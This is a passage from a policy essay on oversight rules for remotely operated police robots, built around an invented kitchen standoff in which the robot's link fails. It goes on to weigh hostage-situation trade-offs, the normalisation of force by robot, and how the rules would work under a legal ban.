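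At 18:10, officers close the street and move the neighbours out. A lieutenant takes command and puts an entry team behind cover. She sets the robot's purpose, which is to find out whether he is hurt, whether anyone else is inside, and whether he will talk. She records the legal ground for entering.

**18:35.** The operator checks the sound and the link. The robot goes in, and she gives her name and department through its speaker. The man is sitting on the kitchen floor with a knife on the table two metres away. Through the robot's microphone, she hears him tell her to go away.

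**18:55.** The operator proposes picking up the knife with the robot's arm. The observer has a second view from a drone at the kitchen window, on a separate radio link. Both views show that the man's hands are empty and nobody else is in the room. The operator tells the man what she wants to do, and he shrugs. The lieutenant approves this one action.

**18:56.** The link fails when the robot is halfway across the kitchen. The robot stops and locks its arm, and the approval lapses. On the drone's video, the man stands up and walks out of view. As far as the police know, nobody else is in danger, so the entry team stays where it is. An officer tells the man over a loudhailer that the robot has stopped.

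At 18:57, the link returns after a 70-second outage. The table is empty, and the man has something dark in his hand. The observer writes "phone or knife, can't tell". Under the old approval, the operator could have driven the arm towards a man who might now be holding the knife. She backs the robot into the doorway and asks him to step under the lamp. He is holding a phone to ring his sister, and the knife is in the sink.

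**19:50.** After almost an hour of talking, he agrees to come out. The operator radios that both hands are empty and his phone is in his back pocket, so the officers do not mistake the phone for a weapon if he reaches for it. A medic examines him. Reviewers later find that the link failed behind a tiled wall, and the unit adds a tiled room to its training house.

This case is invented, and it could have ended worse. The man could have used those 70 seconds to cut his wrists, out of sight of both cameras, while officers waited outside as the rules required. Stopping the robot protected him from a machine that could not see, but it also left him alone. A second ground robot would have reduced that risk, if the department had one and someone to operate it.

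### Paperwork, hostages and normality

Operators are likely to start ticking off the five checks in Rule 3 without doing them properly. Langer and colleagues describe a choice in regulating AI between checklists, which are cheap but may not show that oversight works, and experiments, which show more but are expensive. They suggest running an experiment when a checklist's result is unclear. These rules rely more heavily on experiments, since several tests use a dead microphone, a cut link or a wrong label, and an operator cannot pass those by ticking a box. A department with two robots may not be able to afford all this, but neighbouring departments could share a test course and trainers.

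The objection about hostages is harder to answer. If the man in the kitchen has the knife to his sister's throat, she may die while the observer looks for a second view. MPRSRU, a regional police tactical team in California, considers a suspect's safety when possible but does not put his life before those of hostages, bystanders or officers. The rules can accept this order of priorities. When delay is likely to kill someone, the commander may drop the attempt to talk and the second view. She may also approve an action in advance on a stated condition, such as the man starting to cut, and renew the approval as it expires. She must keep the live picture, because an operator who cannot tell the sister from the man is as likely to hurt her as to save her.

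The rescue also must not depend on the robot. If the link fails, the entry team has to be ready to go in, despite the danger that the robot was there to avoid. A hostage might still die in the seconds that these checks take. A unit that adopts the checks is betting that they will prevent more deaths than they cause, and nobody has the data to show whether they will.

Opponents of armed robots could also say that a careful procedure for using force makes that force look normal. This objection has some merit, because a commander with an approved form has one less reason to hesitate. Equipment lists can have the same effect less noticeably. Oakland's order forbids using the robot's arm as force, yet it lists a detachable pepper spray canister among the robot's tools. One safeguard is to keep the rules on force in a separate chapter that takes effect only if elected officials vote for it and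 expires after two years. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest considering whether to allow force by robot only where it replaces lethal force with less-lethal force. That limit would rule out spraying a man merely because he refuses to come out.

### If the law bans force by robot

Most of the rules apply even if police robots are banned from using force, because a robot could still enter a bedroom or take something from a person's hand.

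| Subject | If the law allows force | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Weapons stay locked until a commander approves | The unit owns no weapons or irritants for robots |
| Orders | The operator must refuse if she cannot see or hear well enough | She must also refuse any order to use force |
| Information | Needed before force and other acts on a person | Needed before any permitted contact, and before telling officers that someone is armed |
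| Lost link | Weapon and gripper lock | Only the gripper and the robot's position matter |
| Review | Looks at whether the force was justified | Looks at whether the contact was really force |

The last row is included because the effect of a ban depends on how it defines force. A footnote in Oakland's order allows officers to use the robot's arm to push or poke someone to get their attention, or to pull them out of danger. The rescue exception is sensible, but poking is riskier because someone woken by a robot's metal claw may well lash out. A unit under a ban should let its robots touch people only with their consent or to rescue them.

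A ban on armed robots also leaves officers to use any force that is still needed. They may go through the door because of what the robot's camera showed, so an operator who mistakes a phone for a gun can get a man shot even if her robot is unarmed. A unit with unarmed robots therefore needs the second view as much as a unit with armed ones.
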